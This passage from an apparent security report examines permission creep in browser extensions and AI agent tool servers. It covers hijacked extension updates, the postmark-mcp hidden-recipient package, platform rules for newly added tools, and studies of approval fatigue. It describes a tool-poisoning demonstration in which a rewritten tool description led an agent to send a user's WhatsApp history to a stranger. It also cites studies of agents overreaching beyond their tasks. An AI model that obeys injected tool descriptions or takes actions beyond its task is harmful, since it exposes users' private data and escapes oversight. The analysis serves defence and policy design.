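Even so, a developer who sees that graph will probably draw the obvious conclusion. Maddock only wanted to allow pop-ups, but Chrome had no permission that narrow, and the warning accurately described what the extension could have done.

### Asking early or asking in context

In *Why Mozilla shouldn't copy Chrome's permission prompt for extensions*, Palant (2016) had already described the same incentive to ask early that Felt and colleagues saw in Android. A significant share of users never re-enable an extension after Chrome disables it, so developers have to choose between losing users and doing without new features. Palant thought this might help explain why so many extensions request very broad access.

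Google's older guide tells developers not to "future proof" an extension by requesting permissions that later updates may need, but the update rule gives them a reason to do so. An extension that starts with access to all websites can reach new ones without another prompt, while one that starts with a single site risks being disabled each time it adds another. This incentive may explain the finding that more than half of Chrome's extensions requested permissions their code didn't use, but so could carelessness. No study has measured how much of the excess comes from fear of the update prompt.

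Optional permissions weaken the incentive, because a developer can add a feature later without risking the loss of existing users. They work best for features that the user starts with a click. Palant pointed out that they don't suit work an extension does in the background, where there is no natural moment to ask. They also take more effort to build, since the extension has to keep working when the user says no.

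Both browsers offer a more limited permission, `activeTab`, for extensions that only need the page in front of the user. It gives access to the current tab when the user invokes the extension, and in Chrome that access ends when the user closes the tab or moves to another site. Because `activeTab` triggers no warning at installation or in an update, developers who can manage with it have a selfish reason to request less.

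## Why do permission checks miss hijacked updates?

A permission check compares the permissions an update requests with those the user has already approved. It doesn't examine what the new code does with them. If an update makes a trusted extension or tool server harmful without requesting new permissions, the check passes the update. Such a hijacked update may come from an attacker with a stolen developer account, someone who bought the software, or the original developer.

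### What the check can see

The altered "read thread" tool in the mail connector example needed no new permission to start copying mail elsewhere. A check based only on the requested permissions therefore can't distinguish the new version from the old one. Chrome doesn't prompt users about every added permission, but even a browser that did would show no prompt for such an update, because it adds no permissions.

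The permissions already granted limit what a hijacked update can do. If an extension can reach only one website, an update can't read the user's other sites without requesting more access, which Chrome would prompt the user to approve. Unused permissions are therefore riskier than they look, because whoever controls the next update can use them even if an honest developer never did.

Least privilege can't remove the problem, because some software needs broad access to do its job. SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024) describes a Chrome extension from the security company Cyberhaven that can detect when someone tries to copy company files into an insecure tool. The extension can hardly do that without seeing much of what people do in their browsers.

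### Three hijacked extensions

Three cases are well documented. Cyberhaven published its own account of what happened to its extension. McConnell (2021), one of the users who investigated The Great Suspender, describes that case in *Malware in open-source web extensions*. The report on Clean Master and four related extensions comes from Koi, which sells monitoring of extensions and software packages.

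| | The Great Suspender | Cyberhaven | Clean Master and four others |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Users** | About 2 million | More than 400,000 | More than 300,000 |
| **Who released the bad update** | An unidentified buyer | An attacker with access to the developer's store account | Apparently the existing publisher |
| **New permissions** | Yes, to intercept web requests | None mentioned | Not stated |
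| **Time live** | About four months, until February 2021 | About 25 hours in December 2024 | More than a year, from mid-2024 |
| **What stopped it** | Google removed it from users' browsers | Cyberhaven withdrew it and released a clean version | The stores removed it, but installed copies remained |

The Great Suspender was a browser extension that saved memory by pausing inactive tabs. Its creator, Dean Oemcke, handed it to a new owner in June 2020, apparently in a sale. In October, the new owner released a version that ran a script from a domain made to look like a legitimate analytics service. Investigators never established exactly what the script did, partly because the server returned a harmless version to anyone who opened the address directly. They feared it was collecting logins.

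This is the only one of the three cases in which the update is known to have added permissions. According to McConnell, the new owner made minor changes shortly beforehand to justify the new permissions. But most active users received the bad version automatically, according to CNCF's *The Great Suspender*, a case record kept by an open-source foundation. Chrome therefore probably didn't disable the extension, likely because the added permissions carried no warnings that users hadn't already accepted.

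After Microsoft's Edge browser flagged the extension in November, the owner published another version that removed the suspicious code but kept the added permissions. A permission check would have found no difference between the harmful release and its replacement.

Cyberhaven (2024) reports that the attack on the company began when an employee followed a link in a phishing email to a genuine Google consent screen and authorized an app called "Privacy Policy Extension". This gave the attacker enough access to publish in the Chrome Web Store. The employee's account had multi-factor authentication, but Google didn't ask for it. The attacker then added code to a copy of a clean version of the company's extension, mainly to steal access to Facebook advertising accounts, and Google's security review approved it.

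The malicious code in Cyberhaven's Chrome extension was active from 1:32 UTC on 25 December to 2:50 the next morning, and the company's security team noticed it after about 22 hours (Ting, 2024, *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it*). The extension had more than 400,000 users, according to GBHackers' *Cyberhaven Hacked*, but only browsers that updated during those hours received the malicious version. The same campaign may have compromised more than 30 other extensions, with over 2.6 million users between them (Cyberhaven, 2025, *Final analysis*).

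Clean Master had behaved normally for about five years and had Google's "Featured" and "Verified" labels. After the update in mid-2024, it and the four other extensions contacted a server every hour for new code to run. Checking an extension when it updates does little to stop this, because its behavior can change at any hour without another update.

Koi's headline figure of 4.3 million users makes this attack look larger than it was. About 4 million of those users had the group's other extensions, which collected browsing data in Edge, and Koi doesn't describe a harmful update to those. Microsoft told Infosecurity Magazine that it had removed all the extensions identified as malicious from its store (*ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users*).

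Koi also concludes that extension stores review software when a developer first submits it and then stop watching. That can't be the whole explanation, because Google reviewed the malicious Cyberhaven update and didn't catch it.

### Tool definitions that change after approval

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs warned that a tool server could add malicious instructions to its tool descriptions after a user had approved it. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) recommends pinning the version of the server and its tools. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, pointed out that some clients showed users the original description but didn't tell them when it changed, and argued that clients should notify them.

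Willison describes Invariant Labs' demonstration of the problem, in which an agent was connected to two servers. One gave the agent access to the user's WhatsApp account, and the other offered a "fact of the day". Once approved, the second server replaced its harmless description with instructions that led the agent to send the user's message history to a stranger through the WhatsApp server's own messaging tool.

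At the approval step, the tool appeared to be an innocent one for fetching facts. When the agent later tried to send the message, the code editor Cursor showed a confirmation box, but it named a tool the user trusted, and the private messages were outside the visible part of the box. The fact server never had or requested access to WhatsApp. Its rewritten description let it use permissions the user had given to another server, which goes beyond what the extensions did when they misused their own permissions.

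A client can catch this kind of change by comparing full tool definitions. Real attacks that use it may be rare so far. As of April 2026, the vendor PolicyLayer had found no publicly named victim of a tool definition that changed after approval.

### The postmark-mcp package

Comparing tool definitions would not have exposed postmark-mcp, the first malicious tool server that researchers reported in real use. This unofficial email server secretly copied outgoing messages to its developer. Postmark, the email service whose name it used, says it was not involved and had not published its own server on npm.

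Koi, which discovered the attack, found that the package had worked properly for 15 versions. The only change in version 1.0.16 was an added line that put a hidden recipient on every email. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September 2025. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, appeared nine days later.

After the update, the package had the same email tools the user had already approved, and the server could keep using the same key to the user's Postmark account. Approving each email separately wouldn't have helped either, because the user would have seen only the intended recipient and text. The server added the hidden recipient after the call had left the client. The agent then received the usual report that the email had gone out.

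Restricting the server's network connections, which is often good advice, probably wouldn't have stopped the hidden copies either. The server had to connect to Postmark to send email, and the copies could go out the same way.

The harm may have been much smaller than Koi suggested. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, assumed 20% were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organizations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. But The Hacker News reported a total of 1,643 downloads, so the package can't have had 1,500 every week for long. Downloads also include repeat installations and automated copies. Koi calls its figures a guess, and nobody has confirmed how many emails the developer received.

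After Koi contacted the developer, the package disappeared from npm, but installed copies remained. Google could remove The Great Suspender from people's browsers, but npm can't remove a server from someone's computer, so users had to learn about the problem and delete the package themselves.

### What followed in 2026

Several reported attacks in 2026 also involved tool servers, but they relied on getting people to install something that was already malicious. In February, attackers published npm packages with names resembling popular ones, including Anthropic's `claude-code`. Raj (2026) found in *SANDWORM_MODE* that these packages could add a malicious tool server to coding assistants such as Cursor.

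In April, the OECD's *Malicious AI Agent Supply Chain Attack Exploits MCP Server Lookalikes* (2026) recorded a campaign that used lookalike servers and altered copies of real ones to steal credentials. Researchers had observed it over four months. The record is an automatically generated summary and doesn't establish how many people the attack affected.

Extension attacks also continued. In August, *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026) reported a new group of extensions that stole passwords and cryptocurrency.

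Lookalikes and hijacked updates need different defences. Checking who published a server before installing it can expose a lookalike, and would have exposed postmark-mcp, since Postmark didn't publish it. The same check wouldn't have helped a Cyberhaven customer, because the extension did come from Cyberhaven.

### Comparing one version with the next

The code may reveal a harmful update when the permissions don't. A hijacked version usually shares most of its code with the clean one, so a detector can concentrate on the added code. In *You've Changed*, Pantelaios, Nikiforakis and Kapravelos (2020) tried this on 922,684 browser extension versions collected over six years.

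Their system first looks for extensions with unusual ratings, which can be a sign that users have noticed something wrong, and finds the code that turned each one malicious. It then describes the added code by the browser functions it abuses and searches the rest of the collection for similar additions. One known attack can help expose others, even if the extensions have nothing else in common.

However, the first stage depends on users noticing a problem. An extension that fills pages with advertisements will soon get bad reviews, but one that quietly copies browsing history may not. The second stage can find that extension only if its new code resembles a known attack.

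Update times offer another clue. *Time Is of the Essence* (Olsson, 2026) groups extensions with similar update patterns, because operators of large campaigns now vary their code, domains and developer details to avoid detection. This could reveal extensions under common control, but it's less promising for a case like postmark-mcp, where one developer changed one package.

Researchers have built similar detectors for npm, where many local tool servers are published. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) compares tools that search for suspicious code, including some that look at the differences between versions. Another approach, IntelGuard, uses a language model to judge whether a package's code matches its stated purpose. That seems a better fit for postmark-mcp, because adding a hidden recipient is normal for email software and suspicious only when nobody asked for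 it.

Even a detector that is highly accurate in tests can raise mostly false alarms, because harmful updates are rare. Suppose a store receives 5,000 updates a day and one is malicious. A detector that catches 95% of malicious updates and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 50 false alarms a day and at most one real one. The store would have to investigate them all or block dozens of innocent developers every day. *It's not Easy* (2025), a study of machine learning for finding malicious Chrome extensions, also describes the task as difficult.

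Koi says its scanner flagged postmark-mcp because of the change in version 1.0.16, so comparing versions can work in practice. But Koi sells the scanner, and one reported success is little evidence of how many attacks it misses. Comparing versions also requires access to the code, so it doesn't work for most remote tool servers.

### Should updates install automatically?

Turning off automatic updates in response to cases like these could leave users with a malicious version they have already installed. Cyberhaven used automatic updates to replace its malicious version with a clean one. The Great Suspender's malicious version had apparently disabled them, so most users kept it for months after the owner released a version without the suspicious code.

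Freezing a version also means missing security fixes, the problem Mozilla had with Firefox users who declined permission requests. And freezing helps only if the chosen version is clean. Someone who first installed postmark-mcp at version 1.0.16 and froze it there would have kept the hidden recipient.

Still, pinning software to a fixed version can protect users during an attack. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* reports that when attackers compromised npm packages in September 2025, strict version pinning kept users of the company's server registry from downloading potentially affected releases. Stacklok is promoting its own product, but the explanation is plausible because a release chosen before an attack can't contain code added later. Red Canary, another security vendor, warns that pinning can fail or may not cover a whole organization, and recommends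 also checking extension updates.

Delaying updates is a compromise between installing them immediately and freezing versions. If every browser had waited two days, the Cyberhaven attack would have been over before anyone received the bad version. Two days would have been too short for postmark-mcp, which took nine days to appear in the public database, but two weeks would have been enough. The Great Suspender's users would have had to wait about four months for Google to act, although people on its GitHub page raised suspicions within weeks. No realistic delay would have protected users of Clean Master.

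These estimates assume that someone still discovers the attack while everyone else waits. Cyberhaven's own team found the bad version of its extension, and a scanner found the change in postmark-mcp. But users were the first to notice the problem with The Great Suspender, and they would probably have noticed it later if they had all delayed the update.

Delaying updates also creates a security risk. Once a developer publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and target people who haven't updated. Security fixes could skip the delay, but someone other than the developer would have to decide which updates qualify. Otherwise, an attacker could label a malicious update as a security fix.

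### Signed releases and changes of owner

A signed release includes cryptographic proof that someone with the developer's private key approved that exact version. Signing would have been a strong defence for Cyberhaven if browsers had refused unsigned updates, because the attacker could publish through the company's store account but didn't have its signing keys. At the time, Cyberhaven complained that the Chrome Web Store didn't let it sign the extension. It planned to host the extension itself and have its desktop software verify each copy.

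A signature shows who approved a release, but not whether that person is still trustworthy. It wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp, because the developer who added the hidden recipient could have signed that version too. It also doesn't help when a developer sells the software and hands over the signing key.

When an extension is sold, users need to know that the owner has changed. Oemcke announced the transfer of The Great Suspender on GitHub without identifying the buyer, but most users had no reason to look there. A notice in Chrome could have reached them about four months before the harmful update, in time to remove the extension. McConnell describes a similar sale of Nano Defender, which had more than 200,000 users. Its new owners began collecting personal data immediately, so a notice would have had to reach users before the new owners could publish anything.

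Notices of a change in ownership don't always help users. Many buyers are honest, and users may learn nothing about a buyer's intentions from its name. An owner can also sell the company or share the account without officially transferring the extension. When an attacker steals a developer's account, there is no transfer to announce, and the developer is the one who most needs a notice. Cyberhaven's security team now receives the store's release notices, as its engineers do, so that somebody can spot an update the company didn't make.

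For remote tool servers, watching for a new address is no substitute for such a notice, because a buyer can keep the old one.

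## What do agent platforms do when a tool server adds an action?

ChatGPT withholds a custom server's new tools from a company's users until an administrator updates the approved list. Claude usually makes a new tool available and relies on someone to approve its calls, so what happens next depends on earlier settings and on how the tool's developer labelled it. But in both products, a broad setting can make a new "send message" tool available before anyone at the company has reviewed it.

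Errico and colleagues point out that the Model Context Protocol doesn't enforce any authorization or access control, so each platform has to write its own rule for new actions. OpenAI's rules below date from August to December 2026. Anthropic's documents are undated.

### ChatGPT freezes the tool list

A company can connect ChatGPT to a custom tool server, either its own or an outside developer's. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, updated around 21 October 2026, explains that ChatGPT then uses a "frozen" snapshot of the server's tools and their inputs. When the developer changes the server, the snapshot stays the same until an administrator reviews and publishes an update.

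On ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu plans, the administrator presses "Refresh" to fetch the current list of actions. New actions are off by default, and ChatGPT compares the old and new versions of any existing actions that changed. Business administrators can also refresh the list, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether new actions are off by default for them.

Suppose the server behind the mail connector adds "send message". The model in ChatGPT still has only "search mail" and "read thread", even if the connector's token already allows sending. On an Enterprise plan, the agent can't send mail until an administrator refreshes the tool list and enables the new tool. If the developer instead adds a "context" parameter to "search mail", ChatGPT doesn't show the model that parameter either, so nothing prompts the model to fill it in.

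The snapshot doesn't cover the server's code. A reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* explains that a published app's tool list is locked, but calls still go to the developer's live server. The snapshot therefore would not stop a "read thread" tool from starting to copy mail elsewhere, nor would it stop the hidden recipient in postmark-mcp.

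Freezing the list can also cause calls to fail when the live server no longer matches the snapshot, although a compatible change, such as a new optional parameter, may do no harm. The error message doesn't prompt users to request an update, and OpenAI doesn't notify administrators that an app needs review. An administrator may first hear of a change when a colleague complains that the connector has stopped working, and will then have to review the diff while people wait for a fix. Users face similar pressure when Chrome disables an extension they depend on.

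### ChatGPT's rules for other apps

Apps in OpenAI's public directory must also pass OpenAI's review. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez described changing one tool description after approval and finding that ChatGPT kept the old one, even after a reinstallation. According to the answer, ChatGPT stores the reviewed version, and any change to the list of tools or to their names, descriptions or inputs requires a new submission. *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission* quotes an OpenAI guideline that gives safety as the reason.

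Administrators can decide in advance what happens when an app gains an action. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, updated at the start of December 2026, offers three choices, although some apps don't support them:

- **Enable all new actions.** "Send message" becomes available without a further decision.
- **Only enable new read actions.** "Send message" stays off, as long as ChatGPT classes it as a write action.
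- **Disable new actions.** "Send message" stays off until an administrator enables it. Actions that were already on stay on.

The first option doesn't cause permission creep if the administrator understands it, but employees may never hear about the new tool, even though it lets the agent send their mail.

ChatGPT may still ask for approval before it uses an available action. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, from late August 2026, gives sending an email as an example of an action that may need extra review. Members of a company workspace can't choose "Always allow" when an approval request appears. But an administrator can select "Allow all actions" for apps that support it, which removes the additional prompts. If "Enable all new actions" is also on, the agent could send an email with a newly added tool that nobody had considered, unless one of OpenAI's other safety checks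 stopped it.

The default can depend on the customer's plan. When OpenAI moved its Google Docs, Sheets and Slides actions into the Google Drive app, it left them off for Enterprise and Edu customers until an administrator enabled them, but turned them on for Business customers. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Smaller companies are less likely to have someone whose job is to review such settings, so fewer Business customers may check them.

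OpenAI notes that approving a scope with a provider such as Google or Microsoft doesn't enable an action in ChatGPT, and that turning off future actions doesn't withdraw consent already given through the provider. An administrator who refuses "send message" may therefore leave the connector with a token that can still send messages.

For Microsoft apps, administrators can approve permissions for actions marked "Upcoming", which ChatGPT doesn't offer yet. This avoids a second request later, but it gives the app authority before any feature needs it, as happened when some Android developers requested permissions early. Administrators can first turn off optional permissions on a review page in ChatGPT, whereas no such page came before Android's old installation screen. On Microsoft's confirmation screen, they can then only accept or cancel the whole request.

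### Anthropic's default for agent developers

Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes the settings for each set of tools in Managed Agents, the company's service for developers who build and run their own agents. Under `always_ask`, the agent pauses before each call until someone approves it. Under `always_allow`, the call runs immediately. Under `auto`, an automatic check decides whether to run the call or refers the decision to a person.

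Tools from MCP servers default to `always_ask`. Anthropic says it chose this default so that tools added to a server later won't run without approval. No other company document discussed here links a default so directly to growing tool lists.

Anthropic's built-in tools default to `always_allow`, even though they include `bash`, which runs commands on a computer and can delete files. The default is probably looser because outside developers can't add tools to the built-in set. The set's name, `agent_toolset_20260401`, also includes a date, which suggests that developers choose a fixed version.

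With the default settings, the mail connector's new "send message" tool becomes available to the agent, but the session pauses when the agent tries to use it and waits indefinitely for approval. This protects the mailbox, but searches need approval too, so an agent that is supposed to sort mail overnight will stop at its first search. That gives developers a practical reason to turn off the approval requirement.

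### When a developer allows a whole server

A developer can apply `always_allow` to an entire server with one setting. Anthropic's example uses GitHub's server, which has many tools that can write data.

The setting applies to every tool on the server that doesn't have its own entry, which normally includes any tool added after the developer wrote the configuration. So "send message" runs the first time the agent calls it, provided the token allows sending. Approving the whole server removes the protection that Anthropic gives as the reason for its default.

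Developers can avoid this by keeping `always_ask` for the server and allowing particular tools by name. The order matters, because allowing everything and then listing exceptions leaves new tools unprotected:

| Setting for the server | Exceptions by name | New "send message" tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ask (the default) | None | Agent pauses |
| Ask | Allow "search mail" and "read thread" | Agent pauses |
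| Allow | None | Runs at once |
| Allow | Ask for "create draft" | Runs at once |

The second row suits the overnight agent, which can search and read without interruption but can't send. But it doesn't protect against changes to a tool's definition, because the exceptions identify tools only by name. Anthropic doesn't describe any check for changes to the rest of the definition, so a "search mail" tool with a new "context" parameter would apparently keep its permission to run.

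A developer who notices a problem and tightens the settings also has to deal with agents that are already running, because the new settings apply only to sessions started afterward.

### Connectors in Claude

People who use Claude itself can add connectors from Anthropic's directory. Anthropic's approach here is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's. A developer can add, change or remove tools by updating the server, without a new submission to Anthropic. A reviewer does have to approve changes to the directory listing, which includes the tools' names. A developer can therefore add a "send message" tool to the server without review, and needs approval only to list its name on the directory page.

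Some connectors have a "Verified" checkmark, which means reviewers have tested each tool. Anthropic cautions that this isn't a security audit and advises users to watch for unexpected changes in how tools behave. Such changes are difficult to notice when, for example, a tool starts sending hidden copies of emails.

New tools often arrive without the user doing anything. The software service Wheelhouse can usually refresh a customer's tool list in Claude remotely, according to Ryo in the company's help page *Refreshing Your Claude Connector to Get New Tools*. Customers only have to do it themselves when that fails.

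The connector's settings then determine what the agent may do. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, an organization's owners can choose "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for all read-only tools, for all write or delete tools, or for individual tools. Anthropic suggests, for example, letting Claude search and summarize email but not send it.

Anthropic's guide doesn't specify which permissions a newly added tool inherits. If an owner has blocked the whole write category, a new "send message" tool would presumably be blocked too. If the owner has blocked only "create draft" by name, it's unclear from the guide whether "send message" would be blocked.

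Enterprise customers can also set permissions for groups of employees. According to Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans*, a setting for the whole connector applies to every tool on it, so it should also cover tools added later. But an owner who wants to separate reading from sending has to choose "Custom" and set each tool. Anthropic specifies that under a "Custom" baseline for all connectors, a new connector stays blocked until someone sets its permissions, but gives no such rule for a new tool on an existing connector.

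When the group's permission and the organization's policy for a tool differ, Anthropic applies the stricter one. If an owner sets "send message" to "Needs approval" for the whole organization, the tool still needs approval in a group whose permission for the connector is "Always allow". Individual users can choose a stricter setting but not a looser one.

By default, members of an organization can't permanently approve a write tool in Claude Cowork, which carries out longer tasks. They have to approve it for each task, and Cowork ignores any permanent approvals they saved earlier. A new "send message" tool would therefore need approval again in the next task, although one approval may cover several emails in the same task.

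### The government version gives new tools more freedom

Anthropic's guide to Claude for Government is the clearest source on new tools. An administrator can switch each of a connector's tools on or off, or leave it unlisted. Claude's desktop app blocks tools that are switched off. For tools that are switched on, the app asks the user for approval every time, and the user can't approve them permanently. The user can turn an unlisted tool on or off and may be able to approve it permanently.

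A newly added tool is normally unlisted, so it is restricted less than tools the administrator has reviewed and allowed. Suppose an administrator allows "search mail" and "read thread", and users have to approve every search. If the server then adds "send message", users may be able to approve sending once and not be asked again.

Administrators can add tools to the policy by name, so they could try to block a message-sending tool in advance, but they would have to guess what the developer will call it. A block on `send_message` presumably wouldn't apply to `send_email`. The rule makes sense for unlisted tools that the administrator considered and left to the user, but it works badly for tools that didn't exist when the administrator made the list.

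### Two other products

Cassidy, which sells AI agents and automated workflows to businesses, gives administrators the same three choices as ChatGPT for new actions: turn them all on, turn on only those that only read, or keep them off until someone reviews them. If its separate approval setting is "Ask before changes", automated workflows can't use tools that make changes at all, which is stricter than having them wait for an approval that may never come.

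Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, decides whether to ask the user before running a tool mainly by how the tool is labeled. According to *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, an independent blog post from April (Vaughan, 2026), it may run a tool without asking if the developer has marked it read-only and the user has chosen a permissive approval policy. It always asks before using a tool marked destructive, and users can block such tools for a particular app. Codex would therefore treat "send message" based on its label, whether or not the tool was there on the first day.

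The table compares the default or documented treatment in each product. "Unclear" means that the sources above don't settle the point.

| Product | New tool | Changed definition | Who decides | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT, custom server** (Enterprise and Edu, October 2026) | Absent until a refresh, then off | Old version stays, and a refresh shows a diff | Administrator | No automatic notice |
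| **ChatGPT, public app** (December 2026) | OpenAI reviews it, then the workspace's setting applies | Old version stays until OpenAI approves the new one | OpenAI, then the administrator | Unclear |
| **Managed Agents** (undated) | Available, but asks before each call | Apparently keeps the tool's existing permission | Developer of the agent | Whoever answers the approval request |
| **Claude connector** (undated) | Available, and approval depends on settings and labels | Can take effect without another review | Owner and user, within the owner's limits | Unclear |
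| **Claude for Government** (undated) | User decides, possibly permanently | Unclear | User, unless the administrator has listed the tool | Unclear |
| **Cassidy** (undated) | On, on if it only reads, or off | Unclear | Administrator | Unclear |
| **Codex CLI** (April 2026) | Depends on its label | Unclear | User's approval policy | User, if Codex asks |

### Who decides that a tool is read-only?

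Many of these rules depend on whether a tool reads or writes, and the tool's developer usually labels it. MCP has four optional labels, called annotations or hints. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that doesn't change anything, `destructiveHint` one that may do damage, `openWorldHint` one that deals with outside systems, and `idempotentHint` one that has no further effect if the agent repeats the same call.

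If a developer leaves the hints out, the protocol defaults to the riskiest case, in which the tool can write, may be destructive and reaches outside systems. The specification also requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. But each client decides which servers to trust, and a server that deserved trust may later change owners.

Anthropic tells developers that Claude can run tools labeled read-only without confirming each call, but always prompts the user before running those labeled destructive. If a developer labels "send message" read-only, by mistake or on purpose, the agent may be able to send messages without asking. The same wrong label could exempt the tool from approval in Cowork and, under a permissive policy, in Codex CLI. Codex treats a tool with both labels as destructive, but this doesn't help if the tool is labeled only read-only.

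Both companies check tool labels before listing an app. OpenAI says incorrect or missing labels are a common cause of rejection, and Anthropic's *What is MCP?* attributes 30% of rejections to missing labels. Anthropic also rejects tools that combine reading and writing, because no single label would fit them. These checks are useful, but in Claude they apply only to the tools a developer submits for review. If the developer adds a "send message" tool later, they can label it without anyone at Anthropic checking.

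Even an honest developer may not know whether to label a tool that sends email as destructive. The tool meets OpenAI's definition, which covers outcomes that are hard to reverse, because a sent email can't be taken back. Anthropic wants the label on tools that modify or delete data, and sending an email arguably does neither. Under the protocol's own definition, a tool that only adds something isn't destructive.

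Tools without a clear label can end up in a category that nobody thought about. Netlify, a web hosting company, recommends that customers choose "Always allow" for a third group in Claude's settings, "Other tools", while its tools that write data should ask first. That may be sensible for Netlify's own tools, but if a company copied the advice for its mail connector and an unlabelled "send message" tool fell into this group, the company would have approved sending in advance. Custom connectors are most likely to have this problem because most of them don't label their tools.

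A company can instead label the tools itself. IBM's gateway, a program that sits between agents and tool servers, lets its operator set the hints on each tool the gateway discovers. The operator has no reason to make a tool look safer than it is, but must judge every new tool, usually without seeing its code.

A correct read-only label doesn't make a tool harmless either. "Only enable new read actions" would keep "send message" out of ChatGPT but could let in a tool that reads attachments or the user's whole address book. The Android keyboard app that uploaded people's call histories had gained only permission to read. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers are still discussing what the labels should cover, and the group responsible for them counts six separate proposals for changes.

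### Offering more power at a separate address

A developer can also avoid the problem by leaving the original connector as it is. Anthropic lets a developer list a connector with safe defaults in the directory and offer a second one, at a different address, to business customers who need more. The mail developer could keep "search mail" and "read thread" in the listed connector and offer "send message" only in the second. Companies that wanted to send mail would have to add the second connector, and the others would see no change.

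The second connector would also need its own token, so the first could keep a read-only token. This works only if the developer specifies the scopes each connector needs. Otherwise, Anthropic explains, Claude requests the scopes that the connector's sign-in service publishes, which may be broader than necessary.

Developers have little incentive to set up a second address for a new action. Claude treats that address as a custom connector, which Anthropic hasn't reviewed and never suggests to users. A developer who instead adds "send message" to a Verified connector apparently keeps the checkmark.

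## Can users, automated reviewers or the agent itself judge each request?

In tests, people who approve an agent's actions one at a time miss most dangerous requests, and they miss more as the prompts accumulate. Automated reviewers catch far more of the obvious cases but often misjudge what the user has agreed to. Some agents almost never choose a more powerful tool than the task needs, while others do so in more than half of test tasks.

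### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic built its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. Other researchers have since repeated the figure from this page, which doesn't give the number of users or prompts behind it. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

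A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. Suppose 70 of 1,000 requests should be refused. A careful user refuses exactly those 70 and approves the other 93%. Someone who refuses 70 requests at random also approves 93%, but lets through about 65 of the 70 that should be refused. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know which requests should have been refused.

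The rate also leaves out people who avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. These figures may be better evidence of approval fatigue than the 93%, although turning off prompts can be reasonable in an isolated test environment where the agent can't do much damage.

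Users are pickier about some other decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. A plan is easier to read than a shell command, and people presumably care more about what it contains. But someone may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure attention to security.

### What people caught in a test

Anthropic also ran an experiment with requests it knew to be dangerous. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

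Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused six commands that the reviewer allowed, so blocking every command that either one refused would have raised the reviewer's block rate by less than one percentage point.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is the most direct evidence so far of approval fatigue in people who supervise agents. Fatigue can't explain all the approvals, though, because five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

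The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a study could do real harm. People are probably more careful with their own systems. Anthropic also sells the reviewer that did better, though it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Software practitioners describe themselves as more careful than this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 of them and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. About three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges. A third admitted they had become less careful over time.

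These are self-reports, and Android users overstated how careful they were. If people really do save their attention for requests to write or delete, they will tend to miss harmful requests to read. Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, although a tool needs only that to collect someone's private mail.

### Approving what the task didn't require

Most connector users aren't programmers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and money. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks, which Yan calls overreach.

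One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions that an automated reviewer passed to them. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 34 | 44 | 35 |
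| **Prompts per person** | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| **Time spent, including setup** | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| **Overreach prompts approved** | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| **All overreach blocked** | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent acted, and then they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. The group's 67% approval rate isn't fairly comparable with the other two, because people who had set a category to "never" didn't get those prompts. But the last row, which includes every overreach action, shows the same pattern.

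The reviewer in the second group referred all seven overreach actions to the user, but only three of the eleven necessary ones. Users then approved nearly half of the overreach, so referring difficult cases to a person helps only if that person judges them well.

Some of these approvals made sense, since a user can reasonably welcome help they didn't request. Nearly everyone, for example, let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Others are harder to defend. Participants in the group with rules approved 24 of the 56 overreach prompts for actions they had earlier said the agent should never take. However, no real money or messages were at stake, and the study covered a single scripted day, so it can't show how people would adjust their rules with experience.

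### What an automated reviewer takes into account

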